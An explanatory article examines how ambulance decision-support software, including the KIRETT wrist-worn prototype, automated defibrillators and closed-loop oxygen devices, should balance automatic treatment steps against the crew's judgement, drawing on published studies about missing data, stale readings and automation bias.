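# When Decision-Support Software for Ambulance Crews Should Defer to Human Judgement

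## What decision support does on an emergency call

Decision-support software gives an ambulance crew information, a risk estimate or a proposed next step specific to the patient they are treating. The crew may consist of paramedics, emergency medical technicians (who train for less time and may give fewer treatments) or, in some countries, nurses and doctors. They work under a protocol, the written treatment rules of their service, which a medical director usually approves. For each condition, the protocol sets out a treatment path, an ordered series of questions and actions such as checking the patient's breathing, measuring blood pressure, giving a specified dose of a drug and measuring again.

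Ambulance protocols vary from place to place. In the United States, the association of state ambulance officials, NASEMSO (2022), publishes model guidelines that states, regions and localities may use or adapt. The University of Arizona's *Administrative Guidelines* (2026) start from that model and add other practices and the requirements of Arizona law. Software that encodes one service's protocol can therefore be wrong for a neighboring service.

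### From arrival to handover

In *The effect of a Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS) on compliance*, Andersson Hagiwara, Suserud and colleagues (2014) divide an ambulance mission into seven phases, from receiving the call to handing the patient over at hospital. They suggest that the on-scene phase demands the most judgement, because the crew is away from the vehicle and has little to consult. At the Swedish station they studied, the main guideline was a 194-page file, with one copy between the ambulance's front seats and another in the back.

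Suppose a crew is called to a 74-year-old man who is short of breath in a third-floor flat. The crew first checks for anything that could kill him within minutes: a blocked airway, failing breathing or circulation, or falling consciousness. A slower survey follows, for which the University of Arizona's *ALS/BLS General Administrative Guideline* (2026), covering advanced and basic life support, lists baseline vital signs, a structured history (when the trouble began, what makes it worse, allergies, medicines, past illness) and, where the case calls for them, blood glucose and temperature. The crew then turns to the guideline for his particular condition, decides whether he needs transport and where to, and repeats the measurements at least every five minutes if he is unstable and every fifteen if he is stable.

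Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing prehospital decision-making*, interviewed 20 crew members from four agencies in a north-eastern American city. The critical decisions they identify on scene are which protocol to follow, which drug to give and how much, and which hospital to drive to. Choosing a protocol is hard when a patient is breathless, because fluid on the lungs, pneumonia and asthma can all be the cause and need different treatment. The crew has to tell them apart with a stethoscope, a monitor and its own experience, without the scanners and laboratory that help a hospital do so. One paramedic described the method as physical examination and "educated guesswork".

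What a crew can measure depends on the vehicle. *The Alternative Pre-hospital Pathway team* describes a specialist Irish team that carries a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) machine, which traces the heart's electrical activity, and instruments that measure exhaled carbon dioxide, oxygen saturation, glucose and temperature. Much of this is familiar ambulance equipment, but most crews don't have the team's portable blood analyser, ultrasound machine or laptop with access to hospital records.

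Crews often lack the patient's medical history as well as laboratory results. Paramedics told Bai and colleagues of elderly patients who keep their pills in unlabelled containers or in old bottles from other medicines. American crews commonly call an emergency physician before critical decisions, but this help is slow. One paramedic reported waits of up to 20 minutes, during which acting alone could bring a reprimand. The radio also has dead zones, and the physician cannot see the patient.

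The lack of free hands is probably the most awkward shortage for software. Crew members do not type in soiled gloves, and many leave their records until after the handover. A program that depends on typed entries may therefore receive its data an hour after the decision it was meant to support.

### What the software puts out

The simplest tools are protocol look-up and dose calculators, and crews use them every day. In *A multinational cross-sectional survey on the use of AI-based voice assistance systems*, Möllenhoff, Uleberg and colleagues (2026) asked 401 ambulance staff in Germany, Norway and Switzerland in the summer of 2024 which digital tools their stations had. Of these, 84% reported digital documentation, 56% a medical knowledge base (89% in Switzerland but 35% in Germany), and only 13% a video or similar link to a remote physician. The respondents were volunteers and probably keener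 on technology than their colleagues. As the American interviewees pointed out, a look-up tool only helps users who already know which drug or protocol to look for.

Guided treatment paths go further by leading the crew through the questions in order. With the Swedish system, which ran on a handheld computer, the crew checked for life-threatening problems, took the history, and picked a chief symptom. The system then listed further examinations and possible diagnoses, with links to treatment plans. Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues scored the records of 371 patients against 33 assessment steps. Crews recorded about 53% of the steps before the system was introduced and about ten percentage points more afterwards, with no significant effect on time at the scene. The study covered one station with ten staff and had no comparison station. It counted any step missing from the record as not done,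 so part of the gain may be better note-keeping. It did not measure whether patients fared better.

Crews do not always use such a tool. Porter, Dale and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation and use of computerised clinical decision support (CCDS)*, studied a web-based system that two British ambulance services were trialling for older people who had fallen. Bai and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on a tool of this kind, report that crews used it for 12% of eligible patients and often filled it in afterwards to document what they had already decided.

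A risk score turns a few observations into a number, such as the probability that a patient needs hospital care. *The Safety INdEx of Prehospital On Scene Triage (SINEPOST) study* (2022) derived one from ambulance records and emergency department outcomes to help crews decide whether to take a patient to hospital. All of the patients studied had gone to hospital, so the model's data exclude people whom crews left at home. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Emergency Care* (Zarei, Downs and Torgerson, 2025) found that machine-learning models consistently predicted outcomes better than the older scores based on vital signs, but better predictions need not lead to better decisions on scene.

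Automatic interpretation of heart rhythms is the oldest successful form of decision support. Ambulance services have relied for decades on automated external defibrillators, which analyse the rhythm of a patient in cardiac arrest and determine whether a shock is appropriate. Newer algorithms attempt harder tasks, such as detecting signs of a heart attack in the ECG. In *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, Miles, Brady and colleagues (2026) reviewed 236 publications from 2013 to 2024, of which 75 concerned care on scene. For rhythm detection in cardiac arrest, they report areas under the curve above 0.90, meaning that the algorithm ranks a random positive case above a random negative one more than 90% of the time. For acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, sensitivity was 85–90%, so the algorithms missed 10 to 15 of every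 100 patients who had it. Fewer than 15% of all 236 publications described a working clinical deployment, and fewer than 5% described one that was both sustained and evaluated.

Assistants built on language models, which listen to the crew or answer spoken questions, are at an earlier stage. According to Möllenhoff and colleagues, voice-based systems for decision support or documentation in ambulances are still prototypes that their makers have tried in laboratories or on old records. None of the 401 survey respondents knew of a voice assistant made for ambulance work. The survey and the literature that Miles and colleagues searched both stop in 2024, so they could miss a pilot from the past two years.

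London Ambulance Service (2025) is a better guide to more recent adoption. In the control room's clinical hub, senior paramedics assess patients by telephone. The service introduced a tool there that transcribes the conversation and drafts structured notes for the paramedic to check and approve, but does not recommend treatment. Hub staff and their colleagues treat around a fifth of London's emergency callers by phone, and the service had extended the tool to cover most of those callers. Ambulance crews had only tested it, and the service was still evaluating its use in ambulances. The service promises care for hundreds of extra patients a day but does not give the measurements behind that figure.

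### Levels of automation

These products differ in how much of the work they take over. The standard vocabulary for this comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so a device may gather data entirely by itself and leave every choice to a person.

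*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reprints a version of the automation scale that runs from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. The difference between levels 5 and 6 is large for an ambulance crew. If the crew doesn't answer, the treatment goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5, and a crew with both hands on a patient will often not answer.

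| Software | Furthest function it performs | What the crew still does |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic note-taking | Gathering information | Checks the notes; makes every clinical decision |
| Protocol look-up | Gathering information | Picks the protocol and applies it |
| Dose calculator | Analysis | Picks the drug, checks the weight, gives the dose |
| Risk score or ECG interpretation | Analysis | Decides what the result means for this patient |
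| Guided treatment path | Narrowing the choice of action | Picks the symptom and diagnosis; treats |
| Language-model assistant that proposes treatment (prototype) | Choosing an action | Accepts or rejects the proposal; treats |
| Semi-automatic defibrillator | Choosing an action | Presses the button |
| Fully automatic defibrillator | Carrying out the action | Attaches the pads; keeps everyone clear |

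A small design change can move a product to a different place in the table, though the screen may look much the same. If a guided path reads the blood pressure from the monitor and skips to the next treatment without asking the crew, it has made an automatic branch, because it selects between treatment steps from data alone.

Cummings reports the criticism that the scale divides work between person and machine and neglects how the two might work together, but she adds that nobody intended it as a rigid design rule. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, accept that models of this family may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are therefore best used to state who does what, since they do not predict which arrangement will be safe.

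According to Cummings, tasks that follow if-then rules are good candidates for automation if uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. A treatment protocol is made of if-then rules, which is why automating it is attractive, but work on the street doesn't meet either condition very well. She also warns that a computer will execute a procedure more consistently than any person, even if sensor readings have led it to select the wrong one.

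### Deferral and the reasons for it

Decision-support software defers when it leaves a decision to a person instead of making or recommending it. It escalates when it brings that decision to someone's attention, first the crew's and then, if needed, a remote clinician's. It can defer without escalating. For example, if it leaves a field blank because the blood pressure is missing, a crew busy with an oxygen mask may never notice.

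An override is the crew's decision to act against, or undo, what the software proposed or did. How easy this is depends on the level of automation. The crew can simply ignore a suggestion, but it cannot take back a drug that is already in the vein. Someone must also notice the error, which automation bias makes less likely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, instead of checking for oneself.

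The case of the breathless man in the flat can illustrate every kind of reason for the software to defer. The first is that data may be missing. If the crew suspects fluid on the lungs, the protocol may call for a nitrate, which can dangerously lower blood pressure in someone who has recently taken sildenafil. The man is too short of breath to answer questions, and his pills are in an unmarked box, so the software lacks the fact that would settle whether to give the nitrate.

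Data can also be present but unreliable. An oxygen reading of 79% from a cold, trembling finger may be an artefact, caused by movement or poor contact rather than the patient's condition. A blood pressure from twelve minutes ago may have been accurate when it was taken but now be out of date; for an unstable patient, the Arizona guideline would have required at least two more readings by then. Bad data are in one respect worse than missing data, because the calculation still runs and produces an answer that looks like any other. Cummings gives the example of Air France flight 447, which was lost in 2009 after iced-up sensors gave the pilots false information that they could not make sense of in time.

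The remaining reason is that the decision sometimes depends on something no sensor records, however good the measurements are. The man's daughter says that he is not himself today. Under REMAC's *Unified Prehospital Treatment Protocols* (2026), the rules for ambulance crews in New York City, a change that worries relatives or acquaintances who see the patient often is one ground for a "high index of suspicion" that something serious is wrong. The way an injury probably happened is another. A designer could add a tick-box for a worried relative, but whoever ticks it has already listened to the daughter and done the hard part, judging how much weight to give her worry.

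Better equipment would reduce missing data and catch some of the bad readings, but it would do little to capture what the daughter knows. The crew's next step also depends on the problem. They may need to search for the pill packet, warm the finger and try the probe again, or sit down and ask the daughter what has changed. An "insufficient data" message could apply in all three cases, so it doesn't help the crew decide what to do next.

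## How treatment sequences are coded, and what happens when software chooses the step

Before software can propose a treatment step, someone has to convert the written protocol into a form a program can follow. The University of Siegen in Germany and two companies developed KIRETT, a wrist-worn prototype for ambulance crews, between July 2021 and June 2024, and have published an unusually full account of this conversion. The device receives vital signs from the crew's patient monitor over Bluetooth and estimates the type of emergency with a model trained on past missions. It then leads the crew through a treatment path on a small touchscreen.

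### From a manual to a graph

KIRETT's content comes from the manual of 37 treatment paths and 39 standard procedures that crews use in the district around Siegen. Nadeem, Zenkert and colleagues (*KIRETT*, 2025; first presented in 2023) tried to extract this content with text-mining software but ran into difficulties, so they modelled the manual by hand and took their questions to medical experts.

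The result is a knowledge graph, a network of 3,046 nodes linked by 4,467 relations. Each node holds a question, an action or a piece of information. Decision nodes are the most common type. Some ask for a yes or no ("Does the patient have fever?"), while others offer several answers, such as the different sounds a crew might hear through a stethoscope. Procedure nodes call for a medical procedure, and invasive procedures have their own node type because they need more care. Action nodes cover other tasks, such as calling a doctor or driving to the hospital. Display and warning nodes, which the crew can open or ignore, are outside the main sequence and contain doses, contraindications (reasons to withhold a treatment) and reminders.

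Where several nodes could follow, the designers numbered the relations by priority. R1 comes first, then R2, and the crew should follow Rn only when no other relation applies. The options appear on the screen in the same order, so that the most likely answer comes first.

A crew can switch between treatment paths. Jump nodes link in both directions to every treatment path, every standard procedure or every group of diseases. Another kind of relation joins similar steps on different paths. For instance, many paths include an ECG, so a crew that finds something unexpected in the trace can move straight to the path that deals with it.

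Some nodes also specify a required value, such as the pulse, with a minimum and a maximum. When the crew reaches the node, the program fetches the value from the monitor or the device's own database and shows it beside the question. In a second paper with the main title *KIRETT*, Nadeem, Zenkert and colleagues (2025) count how often the manual needs these values. At least one appears in 29 of the 37 treatment paths and 20 of the 39 standard procedures. Age comes up most often (42 times), followed by systolic blood pressure (34 times). By their classification, a device can measure only about half of the values in the tally, and the others depend on a database entry.

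The path for low blood sugar shows how the parts work together. The crew follows it when a reading is 60 mg/dl (3.3 mmol/l) or below. At the next node, the crew checks whether the patient is awake and able to swallow. If so, they give glucose by mouth. A patient who cannot swallow could choke on it and needs another route, such as a vein. The crew then takes a second reading, which leads to a yes-or-no decision about whether the blood sugar has risen enough. If it hasn't, they give another dose. The program can show the latest reading next to the target, and the crew approves the decision.

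### Order and choice

Nadeem and colleagues use a directed graph, in which links have a fixed direction. They argue that an undirected graph would impose no order on treatment and might endanger patients through "an undesired freedom of choice".

They are right that direction enforces order, which matters because the question about swallowing protects the patient only if it comes before the glucose. But direction does little to limit choice, which depends mainly on how many exits each node has. With 4,467 relations and 3,046 nodes, the average node in KIRETT has about 1.5 exits. If every relation worked both ways, the average would be about 2.9, but most of the additional moves would lead back the way the crew came. The directed graph also contains a jump node from which the crew can pick any of the 37 treatment paths. The designers evidently wanted that freedom, sensibly, because a crew's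 first impression can be wrong.

A designer can set the order of steps separately from the choice of steps. A menu at every stage fixes the order but leaves the choice open. A checklist can require five examinations but let the crew do them in any order. The checklist often suits a two-person crew better, because one of them can take the blood pressure while the other asks about medicines. A fixed order is useful where one step makes the next one safe. Elsewhere it may only reflect the habits of whoever wrote the manual. In *Comparing Knowledge Source Integration Methods for Optimizing Healthcare Knowledge Fusion*, Nadeem and Fathi (2025) compared the Siegen path for acute coronary syndrome with the same path in another German manual. Some steps were in different positions, and the other manual had some that Siegen's lacked.

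The KIRETT graph is weakly connected, meaning that a route exists between any two nodes if one ignores the direction of the links. Crews can follow links only in the permitted direction, so they could never reach a treatment node that has links leading out but none leading in, even though the graph would still be weakly connected. Anyone checking such a graph for safety should follow the links in the permitted direction from the start node and confirm that every treatment can be reached and every loop has a way out.

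### Letting the graph decide

In the designers' first description of the graph, the crew confirms each recommendation with a tap, which the designers present as a safety layer. In their paper on vital signs, Nadeem and colleagues suggest that the screen could also color a value outside its range, or show a warning if the value is very worrying. If a value points in "a very clear direction", the program could make the decision itself and skip the step. The crew would see that this had happened and could undo it.

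The expected benefit is faster treatment, particularly when a patient's condition changes suddenly. Nadeem and colleagues do not report how much time this would save or specify how clear a value must be for the software to choose the step. Readings of 30 and 59 mg/dl both fall below the threshold for low blood sugar, but a handheld meter is not accurate enough to tell 59 from 61.

Nadeem and Fathi propose an extension that would show the crew probabilities for the relations and let them decide whether to follow a path. The probabilities would be calculated with a Bayesian network, a model of how knowing one fact changes the probability of others. The idea is still a concept, and its worked example shows that the probabilities can be misread. The example sets the probability of "male" given "acetylsalicylic acid" (aspirin) at 0.7, and the paper suggests that this could mean aspirin reduces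 symptoms in men. It would actually mean that 70% of the patients who received aspirin were men, which could be true even if the drug did nothing. A paramedic might notice this mistake on a screen, but nobody would see it if the software used the number to choose a branch automatically.

### Four designs and an old reading

Suppose a crew measures a blood sugar of 48 mg/dl at 10:00 and gives oral glucose at 10:04. At 10:20 the crew reaches the re-check but has not yet taken a second reading, so the newest value in the database is still 48. The next step depends on how much the software does with that value.

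| Design | What happens at the re-check | What can stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The screen asks whether the blood sugar has risen, and the crew has to find out | The software does not use the old value |
| Propose and confirm | The screen shows 48, proposes more glucose and waits for a tap | Someone checks the age of the reading before tapping |
| Act and allow undo | The software moves on to "give glucose" and shows a notice with an undo button | Someone sees the notice before giving the glucose |
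| Act with no way out | The software moves on to "give glucose" and will do so again until a new reading arrives | The crew takes a new reading or puts the device aside |

A second dose of oral glucose will rarely do much harm, so an undo button is probably enough in that case. An old reading that looks normal is more dangerous. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises to 95, then falls again because he has injected long-acting insulin. Half an hour later he is drowsy, but the software still uses the reading of 95 and skips the path for low blood sugar. The crew has an undo button, but the screen shows no action that would prompt them to press it.

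At the re-check, the software should accept a reading only if the crew took it long enough after giving the glucose for the glucose to have worked. This check requires the times of both the reading and the treatment. KIRETT puts a timestamp beside each value, but Nadeem and colleagues describe it as the time when the software fetched the value from the database. If the device works that way, the crew will see the time 10:20 beside a reading that was taken at 10:00 and fetched at 10:20.

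Undo also works only until the crew acts on what the screen shows, because KIRETT changes only the display. After that, undo restores the display but does not reverse what the crew has done. If the software controlled a pump, the glucose would go in at once, leaving no time to undo the step. Skipping a step can be just as irreversible. If the software skips an ECG and the crew then gives a drug that affects the heart, a later ECG cannot show what the heart was doing before the drug.

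### The trial in Siegen

The 2023 paper described plans for tests with ambulance staff, which the university carried out at Siegen's fire station on 29 February and 1 March 2024. Fourteen rescuers worked in pairs on a dummy while a moderator spoke for the patient and supplied the findings. They used the software on a touch tablet and tried on the wrist-worn hardware afterwards. Each pair treated a suspected acute coronary syndrome and at least one other case.

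Nadeem, Zenkert and colleagues (2025) report the interviews that followed in *Rescue Operators' Perspectives on KIRETT Wearable Technology*. Most participants agreed that the paths matched the manual, but they differed on how useful the paths were. Some liked going step by step, while others wanted to see more of the path at once. On several occasions, the rescuers had mentally moved past a step while the device was still displaying it. Nadeem and colleagues note that the display might remind a crew of a forgotten task but can also slow the crew down. One participant, who trains other rescuers, said, "Diagnostic thinking needs to go past the treatment paths from the manual."

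A button that lets the crew skip a step would solve the problem they had, which was that the device was slower than they were. Automatic skipping might also speed up the device, but the software would choose which steps to skip based on its measurements, not on the knowledge of the case that led the rescuers to skip them.

*Quantitative Evaluation of KIRETT Wearable Demonstrator for Rescue Operations* (Nadeem, Zenkert and colleagues, 2025) reports questionnaire answers from the same two days about opinions, wanted features and comfort. All 14 participants rated easy cleaning as very important, and half found the box containing the main electronics very uncomfortable to wear. Neither paper counts treatment errors, compares the participants with crews working without the device, or reports a test of automatic skipping.

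The University of Siegen's *KIRETT* project page states that realistic exercises confirmed the device's "reliability and effectiveness in the field". That claim is too strong for exercises in which 14 people treated a dummy in a fire station. *Finalisation of the KIRETT funding project*, published by crs medical, which coordinated the work, mentions figures on the quality of the recommendations but doesn't give them. It also says that users confirm and select the treatment steps by touch, so the finished demonstrator seems to have left the decision with the crew.

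### What crews leave out

One argument for taking choices away from crews is that they leave things out when they decide for themselves. Johansson, Lundgren and Andersson Hagiwara (2022), in *Reasons for bias in ambulance clinicians' assessments of non-conveyed patients*, studied Swedish patients whom ambulance staff had assessed and left at home. They examined 240 records drawn at random from 3,511 missions in 2020 that ended this way, and five cases serious enough for the services to report to the national inspectorate.

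The five patients, aged 69 to 79, had conditions such as a heart attack, sepsis and a ruptured aorta. The rules required crews to complete a checklist before leaving anyone at home. None of the crews had used it, and it would have ruled out leaving any of the five at home. In the random sample, crews departed from the guidelines in 81 records (34%) and completed the checklist in only 16. They documented a pain assessment, also mandatory, for three patients in ten.

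These figures show that omission is common, but not how much harm a compulsory checklist would prevent. Johansson and colleagues chose the five cases because something had gone wrong. They do not report what happened to the 81 patients, or how many people the checklist would have sent to hospital unnecessarily. Some crews may also have done examinations they did not write down.

The study also gives a reason to doubt automatic branches based on vital signs. Of the patients whom crews left at home against the guidelines, 79% had vital signs in the normal (green) category, so software that used only the monitor readings would have flagged no problem with most of them. In most cases, the symptom code, which the crew selects, should have ruled out leaving the patient at home. In three of the five serious cases, the symptoms had eased or gone by the time the ambulance arrived.

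Restricting the choices on a screen also has no effect if the crew leaves the device in the vehicle. The Swedish crews were supposed to take a portable device containing the checklist to every patient, but in the cases the investigators reviewed they normally did not. One proposal after the incidents was for record software that would not let crews sign off a record until they had made certain assessments. This seems better than restricting treatment choices, because it would prevent crews from skipping a check but still let them choose the treatment. Crews would have to use the software at the scene, however, because if they fill in the record later, they have already left the patient.

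### The automated defibrillator

A semi-automatic defibrillator takes a treatment choice away from its user. The user can decide not to press the shock button, but can give a shock only if the device detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. The main one is ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers of the heart quiver and pump no blood.

Under the American Heart Association's accuracy goals for this analysis, the device should recognize more than 90% of ventricular fibrillation (sensitivity). It should withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms, and in more than 95% of flat lines and other rhythms that a shock cannot help (specificity). The goal is presumably strictest for normal rhythms because a needless shock can disturb a heart that is beating properly, whereas the device can still detect a missed fibrillation in a later analysis.

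*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) tested one AED model on 285 patients of the Paris Fire Brigade. Over 3,144 analyses, sensitivity was 94.9% and specificity was at least 99.3% for every type of rhythm. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The study also excluded 362 analyses, including those where three physicians could not agree on the rhythm, so the results leave out the hardest signals.

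Averages can hide poor performance on rare rhythms. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a paper on cardiac arrest in children, the device missed 9 of 85 rhythms that needed a shock and wrongly recommended a shock for 3 of 1,515 that did not. It recognized 71 of 73 ordinary fibrillations but missed 3 of 6 fibrillations with a very small signal and 4 of 6 very fast ventricular tachycardias, which also call for a shock. Hulleman, Blom and colleagues (2018), in *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator*, describe the opposite error. A 47-year-old man's lower heart chambers beat only slowly and occasionally, and not at all during the analysis. The device mistook the weak activity of his upper chambers for ventricular fibrillation, and he received a shock.

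Other software can learn most from how the defibrillator handles an unreliable signal. Chest compressions distort the ECG, so crews conventionally pause them every two minutes to get a clean reading. *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* explains that these interruptions reduce the chances that the shock will work and that the patient will survive.

The Paris device begins analyzing while compressions continue, and after about a minute it can act on a 16-second stretch of distorted signal. On these signals alone, it wrongly flagged 13.5% of flat lines as possibly shockable, which would be far too many if it then offered a shock. Instead, it tells the crew to stop compressions, analyzes five seconds of clean signal and offers a shock only if that confirms a shockable rhythm. With both stages, Didon and colleagues counted 3 wrong shock recommendations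 in 1,465 analyses of rhythms that did not need a shock. However, 28% of patients had at least one unnecessary pause in compressions, typically of about ten seconds.

Trained people make some kinds of mistakes more often than a device does. HMP Global Learning Network's *Journal Watch OHCA Rhythm Interpretation and Survival* summarizes research by Stoecklein and colleagues in which paramedics recognized shockable rhythms well but also gave shocks in 11% of cases of pulseless electrical activity, where the heart produces an organized signal without a pulse and a shock does not help. For the broader category that includes this rhythm, the Paris device advised a shock in under 1% of analyses. The patients and methods differed, so the comparison is only rough.

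Crews at an Australian ambulance service had read heart rhythms themselves for years when, in October 2012, the service introduced semi-automatic analysis and left the decision to shock to the machine. *Manual Versus Semiautomatic Rhythm Analysis and Defibrillation for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Nehme, Andrew and colleagues, 2017) compared 10,224 cardiac arrests under the old protocol with 4,552 under the new one. Among patients whose first rhythm was shockable, the share who received a shock within two minutes of the crew's arrival rose from 59% to 69%. But after adjustment for differences between cases and for trends over time, the odds of surviving to leave hospital were 29% lower under the new protocol (95% confidence interval, 8% to 45% lower).

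This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, so something else may have changed at the same time. One plausible explanation is that the semi-automatic mode required longer or more frequent pauses in compressions. Faster shocks did not bring better survival, and Nehme and colleagues recommend training advanced crews to use the manual method. The value of an automatic decision depends on who would otherwise make it, so the result does not count against defibrillators for bystanders, who cannot read a heart rhythm.

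### Treatment without a button

A closed-loop device, such as a fully automatic defibrillator, measures, treats and measures again without waiting for anyone. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* describes a European trial in which Martinez-Rubio and colleagues connected such a device to 117 hospital patients. The patients were in monitored wards or undergoing heart procedures, so staff were close by. Physicians can program which rhythms the device will treat and how, but they make those choices before the emergency happens.

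L'Her and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic versus manual oxygen administration in the emergency department*, randomly assigned 187 patients to have their oxygen adjusted for three hours by either staff or a closed-loop device. Patients on the device spent 81% of the time within their target range of oxygen saturation, compared with 51% for those managed by staff. Most of the improvement came from spending less time with too much oxygen (4% compared with 22%).

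Oxygen is suited to automatic control because the sensor reads continuously, each adjustment is small, and the device can correct a wrong one within minutes. People are also bad at watching one number for hours. But the trial took place in hospital, where probes stay on fingers better than they do when a crew is carrying a patient on stairs. A device that responds to a false reading of 79% from a cold hand will raise the oxygen when the patient does not need it, which is harmful for some patients with chronic lung disease. More time within the target range also shows only better control of oxygen levels and does not establish that more patients recovered.

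### What the crew loses

A treatment path covers the patients its writers anticipated. One case in the Siegen trial involved empty bottles, a farewell letter and a person who had fallen onto a heater. Such a patient may have poisoning, a burn and a head injury at the same time. KIRETT's designers planned for one device to follow several patients, and its jump nodes let a crew change paths. Neither feature resolves a conflict between two paths that apply to the same patient. For example, a patient who has lost blood may need fluid that their failing heart may not tolerate. An automatic branch would continue down whichever path the crew had opened.

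Skipping a step can also lose an observation that nobody realized the step produced. Suppose the software skips the question about swallowing because someone recorded the patient as fully awake ten minutes ago. That record may still be right, but a paramedic answering the question afresh would have looked at the patient's face and heard him speak, and might have noticed that one side of his mouth was drooping. Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues found that crews recorded more of the assessment when software guided them through it, and automatic skipping could undo some of that gain.

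Crews may also lose the ability to take over. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), the best-known evidence on this, is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranks the automation in each by how late in the task it came and how much of the work it did. When the automation worked, people with more of it performed better and had a somewhat lighter workload. When it failed, they coped worse and were less aware of the situation. These harms were most likely to appear where the automation went from analyzing information to selecting an action. For KIRETT, that means going from showing a glucose reading to choosing the next step from it.

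The experiments came from other fields, such as aviation and process control, and the finding may not apply to ambulance crews. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among operators in a nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Short experiments also can't show what happens to a skill over years. In a small Danish pilot, *Paediatric out of hospital cardiac arrest* (Betzer and Lyngby, 2016), 14 ambulance staff classified 20 heart rhythms. They were right 93% of the time and took 6.4 seconds on average, while a defibrillator took 6.7 seconds and made no mistakes. Danish crews read children's rhythms themselves, so they have a reason to stay in practice. Their accuracy would probably fall if a machine took over the task, though the pilot did not test this.

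Departures from protocol are hard to interpret. In the internal investigations that Johansson and colleagues reviewed, a crew could be justified in departing from the guidelines if it had consulted someone with more medical training. No crew had done so in the five serious cases, but in the random sample, crews had contacted a physician about 23 of the 81 patients whom they left at home against the guidelines. Some of those departures may have been good decisions, and the study did not try to separate them from the mistakes. Johansson and colleagues also cite research that found ambulance guidelines cumbersome and often badly suited to the setting. If a designer treated all 81 departures as errors and removed the option to leave a patient at home against the guidelines, crews would also lose the ability to make any justified ones.

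### Where an automatic step is defensible

The case for letting software choose a step is strongest when its own sensor measures the deciding fact at that moment. Both the defibrillator and the oxygen device meet this condition. The re-check in KIRETT's low-blood-sugar path would meet it if the software confirmed that the reading was taken after the glucose was given. The question about swallowing does not meet it, because someone has to look at the patient to answer it.

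The consequences of a mistake matter as much as its probability. The oxygen device can err often with little harm, because it soon gets another reading. A shock can't be undone, and the case for letting a defibrillator offer one depends on published accuracy goals, thousands of analyses from real emergencies, and a second check whenever compressions have distorted the signal. No one has produced comparable evidence for automatic branches in ambulance treatment paths. The Australian experience suggests that even with such evidence, a service should measure patient survival as well as the software's accuracy and speed.

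By these standards, KIRETT could reasonably go straight to a new glucose reading when it arrives, mark it as low and bring up the next question. It could also withhold the oral glucose step until the crew has answered the question about swallowing, since that restriction protects the patient and has almost no downside. The crew should still decide whether to give glucose into a vein, end the path or leave the patient at home, because a mistake in any of these may be hard to reverse or go unnoticed, and each decision depends partly on things only the crew can see.

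## Data the software cannot obtain

Most of the treatment paths in the Siegen manual behind KIRETT, and about half of its standard procedures, require at least one fact about the patient. Nadeem and colleagues counted how often each fact appears. Age and systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) are the most common, followed by weight, oxygen saturation and heart rate (13 times each), then blood glucose and the patient's own rating of pain (11 times each). A few entries concern the accident, such as the height of a fall or the voltage of an electric shock, which no monitor can supply.

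Crews begin a call with few of these values. Lindskou, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Prehospital Early Warning Scores to Predict Mortality in Patients Using Ambulances*, examined 219,323 ambulance records from northern Denmark. Within ten minutes of the first reading, 82% of the records had a pulse, 73% a systolic pressure, 66% a breathing rate and 64% a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness from 3 to 15. Only 20% had a temperature. Over the whole mission, the figures rose to 93% for pulse, 86% for breathing rate and 42% for temperature. A program that estimates risk early in the call therefore has more missing values than one that does so on arrival at hospital, though only the early estimate could change what happens on scene.

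Values are missing much less often when the monitor records them automatically. In *Emergency Medical Service Responses for Older Adults*, under 5% of automatically recorded vital signs were missing, compared with 45–50% of blood glucose readings, which someone had to enter by hand. *Machine learning models powered by emergency medical services data enhance stroke triage* found a glucose reading in about half of 8,221 ambulance encounters and a temperature in fewer than 7%. The missing glucose readings matter a good deal in stroke triage because low blood sugar can look like a stroke.

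### Why a value is absent

The remedy for a gap depends on its cause.

| Cause | Example | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor | The vehicle carries no blood analyser | Follow a path that does not need the value |
| Not yet measured or entered | The glucose meter shows a number that nobody has typed in | Measure it or enter it |
| Lost connection | The monitor shows a pulse, but the Bluetooth link has dropped | Read the number off the monitor |
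| Patient too ill, young or restless | A finger probe cannot find a pulse in a cold, collapsed patient | Try another site, and suspect poor circulation |
| Unknowable on scene | Nobody present knows an unconscious man's allergies | Follow the protocol's rule for an unknown history |
| Stale value | The blood pressure dates from before the last drug | Measure again |

Software can identify some of these causes without the crew's help. It can detect a dropped connection, and its designers can enter a list of the instruments each vehicle carries. But only the crew can report that a patient keeps pulling off the probe. KIRETT displays "unknown" for any value it cannot get, which tells the crew that a value is missing but not why. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that Bluetooth may have trouble in a moving, crowded setting and needs further testing. If the connection fails, the device could show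 "unknown" while the crew can read the value on a monitor a metre away.

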